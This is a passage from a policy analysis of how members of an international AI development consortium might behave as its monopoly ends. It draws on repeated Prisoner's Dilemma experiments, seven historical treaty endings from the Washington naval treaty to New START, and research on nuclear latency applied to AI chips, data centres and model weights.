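| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
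| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two versions that require 41% confidence, even though backward induction takes twice as many steps in one as in the other. Longer games seem to bring more cooperation because players have more to gain from it, not because the backward reasoning is harder. A long exclusive phase would therefore help only if members benefited from each additional year.

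In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for a first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played. If each round represented one year of a treaty, states would start cheating about a month earlier in each new treaty than in the one before.

Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated far more games than the students had played. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after many games. By the thousandth game, though, cooperation had fallen to 20% in round four and 9% in round five. In the other three versions it soon fell below 10%.

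### Players who refuse to defect first

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment with many more games per person than a laboratory session could practically include. The 94 people who completed the study were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Over 20 weekdays in August 2015, they played up to 20 ten-round games a day against changing, anonymous opponents, averaging 375 games each.

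The first defection came earlier each day for about a week, as in the shorter experiments, and then its timing stabilized. Of the 94 players, 58 had moved towards defecting in the last few rounds. The other 36 hardly ever defected first, even though they earned clearly less than the rest from the second day on. Players cooperated more than 84% of the time throughout the experiment.

Mao and colleagues argue that this stubborn minority stopped the unraveling, as the theory of Kreps and colleagues would suggest. In a simulation without such players, cooperation unraveled back to the first round. When 40% of the simulated players were stubborn, the most common plan among the others was to defect in round nine, and cooperation held for 4,000 games. The minority had to make up about 10% of the population to have this effect.

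The simulated cooperators never changed strategy, but some real players did. One wrote that they had started by cooperating, grew tired of being cheated in the final rounds, and began defecting in the last round, then the ninth, then the eighth. Cooperation was unusually high from the first day. The payoffs favoured it, and players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again.

### How far this carries to governments

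The late drop in cooperation is likely to carry over to a consortium, but its timing does not translate directly, because a treaty has no rounds. The closest equivalent to a round is the time other members need to notice a breach and respond. Players in most of these games saw the other's choice at once and could respond in the next round. With a 2% chance of detection each month, as in the calendar model, a breach would stay hidden for 50 months on average, so a ten-year agreement would contain fewer than three rounds. The encouraging results come from games of eight or ten rounds. In Dal Bó's two-round games with a known end, practised players cooperated only 13% of the time in the first round and 7% in the second.

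Faster detection would make a treaty more like those longer games. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, who concluded that the unraveling argument loses its force when players can react quickly.

Defection also earns more when it is hidden. If a cooperative partner in the easy eight-round game notices nothing until four rounds have passed, always defecting earns 4 × 63 + 4 × 39 = 408 points, the same as eight rounds of mutual cooperation. This removes the 72-point advantage of cooperating, even though the payoffs in each round are unchanged. The calculation is an illustration, not a result from the experiment.

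Laboratory stakes also reset each round, so defecting in the third round does not make defecting in the fourth more valuable. Secret AI work accumulates, and a member with a hidden data centre gains more from each successive month. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, a player whose partner defected first scored 1 point instead of 5 in that round and soon started a new game, whereas a government that falls behind in frontier AI may not get a second chance. The 36 stubborn players showed that some people will repeatedly accept small losses, which is weak evidence that a government would risk one very large loss.

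Most of these experiments had two players per game, and a consortium would probably have more. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied group size in open-ended games, setting the payoffs so that cooperation was equally possible in theory at every size. Larger groups cooperated less. Mao and colleagues' figures suggest that the odds could worsen quickly as groups grow. If each player has a 40% chance of being someone who never defects first, there is a 16% chance that both players in a pair are of this type, and about a 0.03% chance that all nine founding members in MacAskill's plan are. States are not random draws from an online workforce, and several of the nine could not build frontier AI alone, so the true odds are probably better.

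Other differences make the laboratory results too pessimistic about cooperation between states. Players could not negotiate, sign agreements or inspect one another, and a defector usually faced no penalty after the last round, so the calendar model's lasting penalty K was close to zero. The cooperation rate of 3% or 4% in the last rounds of Embrey and colleagues' experiment is therefore a poor forecast for states that will still need each other after the sunset. Mao and colleagues' players sustained cooperation for a month with no formal way to punish cheats or choose their partners.

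Members' inexperience could help or harm a consortium, because beginners in the laboratory were slower to defect near the end but also worse at establishing cooperation. In Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game, players cooperated 48% of the time in their first game and 61% in their eighth. Governments also employ analysts who can work out in advance that partners may defect near the end, so they may be able to plan for it without having experienced it.

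## What states did as earlier agreements ran out

Governments have been through the last years of several agreements that restricted or shared a powerful technology. They had far more at stake than students playing games for small sums, and some left records of what they did in private. For each of the seven cases below, the main questions are when members expected the agreement to end, what they prepared beforehand and how secretly, how long the preparation took, and what followed.

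### The Washington naval treaty

In February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to end a race to build battleships. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) limited capital ships, meaning the largest warships other than aircraft carriers, to 35,000 tons each and their guns to a calibre of 16 inches. It capped total capital-ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship until November 1931. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930 and reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended this pause to the end of 1936 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

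Under Article XXIII (reproduced on ibiblio), the Washington treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and continue until any member ended it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Finke gives the minimum term as around 14 years but then mistakenly says Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period". According to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the treaty came into force when the members deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, so it lasted a little over 13 years and four months.

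The Times called Japan's notice to terminate the naval treaty "universally foreseen", according to a cable in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*. Japan told the US government that it wanted to abolish fixed ratios (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*), and the US secretary of state accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

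By then Japanese designers had been working for months on the Yamato class, which became the largest battleships ever built. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), an enthusiast's history that draws on the papers of the naval architect Yuzuru Hiraga, traces the class to a sketch he made in September 1929. It showed a 62,000-ton ship with nine 45-centimetre (17.7-inch) guns, well outside both limits. Sustained work began in April 1934 with the design of 46- and 51-centimetre guns. In October the naval staff ordered a battleship with at least eight 46-centimetre guns, although Navires et Histoire's *Les cuirassés de la classe “Yamato”* dates the staff's decision to August.

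The Japanese navy considered 24 designs of between 49,000 and 68,000 tons in 1934 and 1935, according to Navypedia. It settled the main features by October 1935 and finished the design in March 1937. Work on the first ship, the Yamato, began on 4 November 1937, ten months after the treaty ended, and it entered service in December 1941.

The gun designers therefore started about 32 months before the treaty expired. If Japan had waited until the treaty expired and then taken as long over each step, it would have begun the first hull in about August 1940, the month it actually launched the Yamato. The 32 months are close to the 30 in the calendar model's baseline case only by chance, because the model's inputs were invented.

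This design work did not break the treaty, which prohibited members from building or acquiring an oversized ship, or arming a ship with a gun above 16 inches, but not from designing ships or developing guns. A compute threshold would leave a similar gap, because it would prohibit a large training run but not the planning of one. Japan also seems to have planned its shipbuilding on the assumption that the treaty would end, since some ships under construction in 1934 could not be launched on schedule in 1937 while the treaty remained in force. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, adds that all the signatories of the interwar naval agreements sought advantage within the limits, and that Germany and Japan also cheated.

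Japan worked hard to hide the size of its new ships. The navy forbade its staff to write down the guns' true calibre and called them a special 41-centimetre type. Builders roofed over part of the dock, according to an old copy of a Wikipedia article.

Foreign governments learned the outline of Japan's plans early but the details very late. In 1936 the US naval attaché in Tokyo warned that the Japanese were designing ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons, according to NavWeaps, which relies mainly on a book by the historian John Prados. The attaché also quoted secret testimony in which the navy minister looked forward to "freedom of action" in the "coming no-treaty period". That February, the Ashburton Guardian's *Secret Building* (1936) reported a claim that Japan would secretly start a 45,000-ton battleship at the end of the year, but British officials believed that Japan could not afford a gigantic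 programme.

In October 1942, when the Yamato was already at sea, US naval intelligence still estimated that it displaced 35,000 tons and carried 16-inch guns. In February 1944, American ship designers worked out from an aerial photograph that it must displace at least 60,000 tons, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical.

The other powers prepared too. A cable of May 1936 in Papers Past reports that the admiralties of the chief powers had planned ships of up to 57,000 tons. The United States did much of its preparation in public, by building up to the treaty limits. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, President Roosevelt persuaded Congress in 1934 to approve more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years.

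The 1930 treaty committed its members to meet in 1935 to frame a replacement (text in the National Library of New Zealand). Japan attended the conference, demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and walked out on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a successor without it. The new treaty was to run until the end of 1942 and required members to tell one another the particulars of new ships before starting to build them (text in the National Library of New Zealand). The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the Naval Institute, treats the failure of the conference as the start of the race that ended at Pearl Harbor. The Japanese battleship Yamato had little effect on the war, and American aircraft sank it in April 1945.

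### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. The United States had originally offered to stop for one year. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the country free to resume but promised to announce any test in advance, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. From then on the pause had no end date, and either side could break it at any time.

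The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off, about 50 megatons, on 30 October. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev had told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would start again in the autumn, which puts the decision at least seven weeks or so before the first test. A series of that size needs bombs, aircraft, instruments and prepared sites, so some of the work had probably started before the meeting, though it is unclear how much.

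During the testing pause, Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, ran a few dozen secret experiments with almost no nuclear yield, mainly to study weapon safety. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961, only two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

In a speech in March 1962, Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. If he was right, consortium members that can order researchers to stay ready will find it easier to maintain latency than members that have to persuade them.

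The pause ended in a burst of testing, but in August 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections.

### Britain after the wartime atomic project

Britain is the closest case to a member starting a national program after a joint project. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it, so British leaders did not expect it to expire. The United States ended it on its own with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 (usually called the McMahon Act), which prohibited sharing secret nuclear information with any other country.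 Few members of Congress knew what the two leaders had agreed.

Britain had already begun to build its own capacity, partly in the open. In late 1945 the government announced a research centre at Harwell, and that December ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. These decisions gave Britain the means to make a weapon later, while its leaders still hoped to keep working with the Americans. In January 1947, after that cooperation had broken down, a small group of ministers decided to make a weapon. They did not tell most of the cabinet, and Parliament first heard of the decision in May 1948, in a brief answer to a planted question.

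Britain took almost six years to build its first bomb, which it tested off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years, with much more money and the urgency of a war. William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, had worked at Los Alamos, as had several of his colleagues. But the Americans had kept the British away from much of the industrial side, above all the large reactors that produced plutonium, so Britain had to work out for itself how to make the material.

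Britain's experience suggests that the end of a consortium might affect its members differently. A country that had sent scientists would know how a frontier system worked, but it could still be years behind if it had never run the data centres. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would keep even those scientists from following Penney in taking their knowledge to a national programme, if their government still respected the clauses once it felt abandoned.

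Building its own weapons also helped Britain regain the nuclear cooperation with the United States that it had lost. After Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, the United States amended its atomic energy law, and in July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement, still in force, to share nuclear weapon information. A government that expects better treatment from its partners once it has its own programme has a reason to start one, even if it would prefer to keep cooperating.

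### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union in July 2015, had restrictions that were to expire at different times. A UN arms embargo was to end after five years, and the cap on the number of working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, after ten. The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could store were to last 15 years, until about January 2031. The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

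The expiry dates in the Iran nuclear deal shaped the argument over it from the start. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that by years 13 to 15 Iran could have advanced centrifuges that reduced the breakout time almost to zero. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, calling the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable", although the centrifuge cap had more than seven years left to run and the enrichment limits more than twelve. He also objected to what the deal left out, such as Iran's missiles. A major party left partly over dates far in the future, much as backward induction would suggest, but Trump's complaint was about what Iran would be free to do after the limits expired, not about secret cheating before then.

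Iran kept some options open. The deal allowed it to continue limited research on advanced centrifuges, under restrictions that loosened over time. In January 2019 the head of its atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for its Arak reactor while agreeing to fill the originals with concrete. Nevertheless, while the United States remained in the deal, international inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was respecting the main limits.

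Iran openly broke those limits about a year after the American withdrawal. It exceeded the cap on its uranium stock in July 2019 and was enriching to 60% by April 2021. The deal's limit was 3.67%, and weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%. Research that the deal had allowed made this easier. We can only infer whether Iran would have raced for a weapon after 2031 if every party had stayed in the deal, because it broke down before the limits were due to expire.

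Britain, France and Germany could restore UN sanctions on Iran without facing a veto, but only until 18 October 2025. In June of that year, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The three governments started the 30-day procedure on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. They had a strong reason to act before their power expired. Members of a consortium may face the same pressure in its final months if their powers to penalise cheating expire when the agreement ends.

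### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. The treaty therefore could not be extended past 5 February 2026, as Albertson (2025) pointed out a year earlier in *Life After New START*.

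Verification under New START stopped well before the treaty's limits expired. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia refused to restart talks on strategic stability and cut off the inspections and data exchanges, according to Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Matthew Bunn*, an interview with a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy. Russia formally suspended its participation in 2023, alleging that the United States was not complying. For the treaty's last three years, the two governments had little means of checking each other's compliance beyond satellites and other intelligence.

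More than a year before the expiry, Vipin Narang, then a senior Pentagon official, said publicly that the department had "begun exploring options" for more launchers and deployed warheads. Adding them was easier for the United States than for most countries because it held reserve warheads that did not count towards the limit. It could load these onto existing missiles and restore launchers it had converted under the treaty. Albertson expected this work to take long enough that any increase would come after the expiry. Russia's advantage was that its factories were already producing missiles and warheads.

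It is much harder to show that the deadline caused this preparation. American planners were responding mainly to China, which was building up its nuclear forces and had never been a party to New START. Albertson argued that a new arms race was already under way before the treaty ended, and that China's expansion would matter most afterwards. He expected a "10-kilometer race over the next decade" more than a dash in 2026. If a consortium had a strong rival outside it, it could be just as hard to show that an approaching deadline caused members to prepare, because preparations against the outsider would look just like preparations against other members.

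In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the New START limits for another year if the United States did the same. Bunn thought it "not a great offer" but worth taking. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. That day, Trump called for experts to negotiate a new and better treaty instead of extending the old one. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

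Albertson had described this kind of informal restraint as an unstable equilibrium that either side could upset with an announcement. He also warned that without treaty data, each side's estimates of the other's forces would become less certain. Planning for the worst case could then drive a build-up even if both governments kept their word, which is Bunn's main worry about the years after the treaty.

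### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970 with a 25-year term. Several states without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, had resisted giving up the option of building them for ever. But the treaty could not simply lapse in 1995, because Article X required a conference at which a majority of the members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

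There is no well-documented case of a member timing a weapons programme for 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term ended. Iraq and North Korea did secret weapons work in the years before, but neither programme appears to have depended on that date. Most states that changed course moved towards the treaty. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, France and China joined in 1992, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined by the end of 1994 and agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

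On 11 May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to stronger reviews every five years, a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments without nuclear weapons had used the deadline to bargain, but after 1995 they had no renewal vote to withhold. A dispute over the unfulfilled Middle East resolution contributed to the failure of the 2015 review conference.

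Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had good reasons to renew it that would not automatically apply to a consortium. Most were unable or unwilling to build a bomb, and each benefited as long as its neighbours did not build one. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, so the countries best placed to race had no reason to wait for the treaty to expire. A consortium's most capable members, by contrast, would have been holding back until it ended.

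### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his plan, is the only one of the seven in which governments jointly owned and ran a commercial system. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the Americans wanted to move quickly on favourable terms, and in return promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later, which they expected to suit them less well. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5%. The interim agreements also ruled out separate regional systems.

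European governments at first considered threatening to set up a rival to Intelsat, but they lacked the technology. Joining helped them acquire it, because the agreements gave members free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. In 1967, two years before the talks on permanent terms opened, France and West Germany openly agreed to build their own communications satellite, Symphonie. It was launched in December 1974 on an American rocket, after the US government had insisted that it must not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

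Negotiations on Intelsat's permanent agreements opened in February 1969, and the interim arrangements stayed in force until the new agreements took effect in February 1973. The new terms capped the American share of the votes at 40% and transferred management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat itself over several years. They kept the language of a single global system but included a procedure for setting up separate ones. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

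Intelsat's four years of negotiation may be the most useful figure for anyone designing an AI development monopoly. MacAskill's draft treaty gives members at most five years after AGI to agree on what follows. If they took as long as Intelsat's members did, the talks would have to start within a year of AGI, when members would probably still be arguing about what AGI had changed.

Intelsat is weak evidence about racing, however. A European satellite took some of its business but did not threaten anyone's security, and militaries set up their own systems. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI involves higher stakes and more important military uses, but they think the differences do not undermine the model. They think some make it more suitable, because the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. But that dependence is mainly relevant to whether a joint project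 would form, and much less to how members would behave as its monopoly ended.

### Comparing the seven endings

| Arrangement | End that members expected | Preparation beforehand | Lead time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | End of 1936 at the earliest, certain from December 1934 | Secret battleship design in Japan, open naval building in the United States | Gun design began about 32 months before expiry | A naval race, with a partial successor treaty |
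| Nuclear test moratorium | No date after 1959 | Secret Soviet preparation for a large test series | At least seven weeks, probably longer | Soviet tests, then American ones, then a partial ban in 1963 |
| Wartime atomic sharing | None, since Britain expected it to continue | British research centre and reactor, partly in the open | Almost six years from the decision to the first test | A British bomb in 1952 and renewed sharing in 1958 |
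| Iran nuclear deal | In stages, from 2020 to about 2031 | Permitted centrifuge research, secret purchase of reactor parts | Unclear, because the deal broke down early | American exit in 2018, open Iranian breaches from 2019, sanctions in 2025 |
| New START | 5 February 2026 | Open American planning for larger forces | More than a year | Expiry without a successor |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Decision due in 1995 | None known that was timed for the date | None known | Indefinite extension |
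| Intelsat's interim agreements | Renegotiation from 1969 | Open Franco-German satellite project | More than seven years to launch | Looser permanent terms, then rival systems |

The documentary evidence is strongest for Japan, where the designer's papers survive, and for the United States before New START ended, where officials described their plans publicly. British records also show ministers building up a nuclear capacity before the joint project closed. For the Soviet Union, Sakharov's account dates the order to resume testing, but only the size of the test series suggests that work began earlier. Iran's research and spare tubes are well established, but their purpose is inferred. Nobody knows how many years before 2031 Iran would have started preparing, or whether it would have waited until then.

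Most of this preparation was lawful. Governments worked on what the agreements allowed, such as ship designs, reserve warheads or some kinds of research, and the Soviet Union had no treaty to break. These cases give little support to the calendar model's central event, in which a member secretly breaks the rules because the end is near. Japan did cheat on its naval commitments, but the Yamato design broke no rule. One explanation is that governments rarely needed to cheat, because the rules left them so much useful work to do. If so, a consortium that closed these gaps might push some of that effort into cheating, and the low rate of cheating under looser treaties would be a poor guide for its inspectors.

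A known date led states to renew the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat, and to extend New START once. The first two would have continued if their members had done nothing, whereas New START expired after its extension. The Washington treaty would also have continued by default, but any one member could end it for all five, and Japan did. Continuing by default therefore seems to help only if the members most able to race also prefer to continue.

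These seven cases are not a fair sample. They are famous because of how they ended, and historians have little to write about an agreement that expired without trouble. Secret preparation may also be missing from the record. If a government never used what it had prepared and kept its archives closed, its case would look the same as one in which nobody prepared. States that distrust one another also often refuse an unlimited commitment, so the hostility that gave a treaty its expiry date may also have caused the preparation. To separate the effect of the date from that of the hostility, a historian would need to compare similarly hostile states, some bound by a fixed date and others by an open-ended agreement. Treaties on major weapons are too few, and too different from one another, to allow that comparison.

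## Deciding which national programmes may stay ready

Most of the preparation in those seven cases broke no rule, so whoever drafts a consortium's treaty must decide how ready members may be to restart frontier development on their own. Governments have argued about a similar question for decades, because plants that make fuel for nuclear reactors can also make material for bombs.

### Latency and hedging

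Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* describes latency as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and expertise needed for nuclear weapons, without having built usable ones. He includes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work and cannot easily write down.

An idea this broad is hard to measure. Researchers used to score countries on factors such as steel production, electricity and the number of physicists. On one of these scales, Colombia and Peru had the highest possible score in 2001, although neither could make the material for a bomb. Sagan, a political scientist, says Greenpeace was misleading when it claimed in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months.

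*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts only plants for the hardest step, making the explosive material, which a country can do by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). It lists 241 such plants, finished or begun, between 1939 and 2012. Thirty-one countries had this capacity, called nuclear latency, at some point, and ten of them went on to build nuclear arsenals. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 countries. Only five of these never had a weapons programme, and another 17 had one at some time but did not become nuclear powers. Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity explain which countries acquired latency much better than energy needs do.

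Hedging refers to a government's purpose, whereas latency refers only to what it could do. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite used hedging to explain why the bomb did not spread to dozens of countries, as many people in the 1960s had feared it would. Levite places hedging between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Fuhrmann describes a hedging state as one that has not decided to build a bomb but develops technology that shortens its path to one in case its security gets worse. Fuhrmann calls a programme restrained if the government persuades others that it will stop there, and unrestrained if its leaders have already decided to arm.

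### Japan and South Korea

Japan is the standard example of a latent state. It has ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and opens its nuclear plants to international inspectors, and no serious analyst thinks it has a bomb. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could build a crude one within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. Scholars disagree about its motives. Fuhrmann lists it among the countries that have hedged, along with Brazil, Germany and Spain, while Whitlark and Mehta describe its present aims as purely civilian. Either way, China and North Korea have to plan for the possibility that Japan would build a bomb in a long crisis.

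South Korea got a different response when it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s. Fuhrmann describes the plant as strictly civilian but writes that South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme after a series of North Korean provocations, including an attempt to assassinate the South Korean president. South Korea gave up the purchase after the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned in 1975 that it would affect the "whole range of security and political relationships" between South Korea and the United States.

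Japan and South Korea were both American allies, and both wanted technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed, but Washington trusted their intentions to different degrees. If a consortium's treaty did not mention readiness, its strongest member could judge the others in the same way, and a data centre that drew no objection in one country could cause a crisis in another.

### Whether latency protects a state

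A latent state might deter attack because it could respond by building a bomb. It might also provoke attack by a rival trying to prevent that. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested both ideas with data on whether one state in a pair threatened, displayed or used force against the other in each year from 1945 to 2000. With other factors held constant, a latent state was nearly 40% less likely to be the target. The result held when they accounted separately for states that were actively seeking weapons. Latent states also seemed 77% more likely to start disputes, but that link disappeared after the same adjustment. Fuhrmann and Tkach call their evidence preliminary and claim only a correlation.

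Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different research design to study violent disputes and found that latency gave no significant protection. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions, and they conclude that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Both results could be right if latency discourages threats and shows of force but does little to prevent fighting. In their later article, Whitlark and Mehta support their doubts with Vipin Narang's argument that even finished nuclear weapons deter only when a state has a suitable plan for using them.

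Comparing latent states with others can mislead, because rivalries and alliances lead states to acquire latency. Any difference may therefore come from their situation rather than their plants. Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024) tries to avoid this problem by estimating how fatal disputes, crises, rivals' foreign policies and the stationing of American troops change when a state becomes latent. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), he finds that adversaries tend to adopt more favourable policies towards states with restrained programmes, while states actively pursuing weapons often face entrenched opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. His theory predicts that even the benefits of restraint will be small and inconsistent.

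The danger of attack is real but limited. A database by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps contains 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb.

Latency has also given some governments bargaining power. West Germany used it to bargain hard with the United States in return for giving up nuclear weapons. But Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, finds that many other states that threatened to build a bomb won nothing. He argues that the threat loses its value when a state gets too close, because others then assume it will build the bomb whatever they offer. Fuhrmann is more optimistic, and thinks a state can still reassure others by complying with treaties and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany,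 the Netherlands and Japan as especially well placed, because they could build a bomb quickly and few foreigners believe they are trying to.

Consortium members would find it harder to reassure others of their restraint. Japan can promise never to build a bomb, and others can judge that promise by its record. A consortium member with a year left before the sunset can promise only to wait a year, because its national programme will then be legal. We therefore cannot assume that the benefits Fuhrmann finds for restrained states would apply in a consortium's last years, when readiness is highest and promises of restraint are about to expire.

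### From enrichment plants to data centres

Large clusters of AI chips are the closest match to enrichment plants because they are expensive and hard to obtain, and inspectors can count them. A stock of chips held on the day of the sunset would be as hard for others to match quickly as a working enrichment plant. Of 18 countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and they took ten years on average to open even a demonstration plant.

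An enrichment plant makes reactor fuel or bomb material and little else, while AI chips can serve hospitals, banks and search engines, so few governments would agree to do without them. The chips can also be switched to training very quickly. At the rate assumed earlier, 10^15 useful operations a second for each H100, a million chips that normally served customers could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under 12 days, if engineers could make them work as one system. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring that begins by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They also want tamper-resistant devices on the chips, so that inspectors can allow more ordinary use with fewer visits.

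Power supply is much weaker evidence of intent. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s, when Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina. Other governments worried about Argentina, which had an active programme to make bomb material, and not about Belgium, which had only the industrial means to start one. A new power station, like Belgium's industry, gives a country only the means to start a programme. Governments will often have honest reasons to build things that are more directly useful for a race, too. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, countries are considering their own uranium enrichment plants as insurance against supply shocks, because Russia has more than 40% of the world's capacity and the United States will ban Russian enriched uranium from 2028. A member that relied on foreign cloud companies could justify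 national data centres in the same way.

A treaty has less control over a programme's trained researchers than over any other part of it. Bombs can destroy a nuclear plant, but people who know how to build one can replace it within a few years. AI know-how is even easier to transfer and use. An engineer who understands enrichment still needs a plant, whereas a researcher who comes home from the consortium with a better training method could explain it to a national team that already has its chips running.

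Uranium ore is the nearest nuclear counterpart to training data, though not a close one. Like ore, most training data is useful for permitted work and is not the hardest input to get. The exception is the output of the consortium's own models. A national laboratory could collect millions of their answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The laboratory would gain some of those models' capability without obtaining their weights.

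The smaller AI models that members are permitted to build resemble laboratory-scale nuclear plants. Fuhrmann calls a state partially latent if it makes only tiny amounts of fissile material in a laboratory, and fully latent if it has a plant that could supply at least one bomb. A compute threshold is meant to keep members at the partial stage, but it becomes less effective each year as algorithms improve. An AI developer could also stop a training run just below the threshold, save the model and resume training later. The limit therefore has to cover all the computation behind a model, including what went into any earlier model it was built from.

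The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for model weights. Every bomb needs its own kilograms of uranium or plutonium, but a thief who copies a weights file gets the whole model and leaves the original in place. A member that copied the consortium's best model would not need a large training run. MacAskill's plan for Forethought would require two thirds of the founding members to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, if engineers can make this work.

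States hesitate to bomb working reactors and reprocessing plants because doing so could spread radioactive material over a wide area, but they would not have this reason to spare a data centre. MacAskill lists strikes on data centres among the threats that governments might make against a United States that developed AGI alone. Readiness in AI may therefore invite attack more than nuclear latency has, although attacking a nuclear-armed state would carry risks.

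### Forbid, tolerate or limit

A drafter who wanted to forbid readiness could start from MIRI's draft, which limits chips, training and research. Members that obeyed such rules would have only a small head start when the monopoly ended. They would also lose useful AI, a loss that Scher and colleagues accept because they think the alternative could be human extinction. A consortium that promised its members the benefits of AI could hardly accept it. The ban would not remove what researchers already knew, and it would force cautious governments to hide their preparations, as dishonest ones would.

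That last effect would deprive inspectors of a useful clue. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and all 21 arguably had a weapons programme. Plants with purely civilian uses were usually public from the start. Inspectors can treat secrecy as a warning sign only if honest governments are free to be open.

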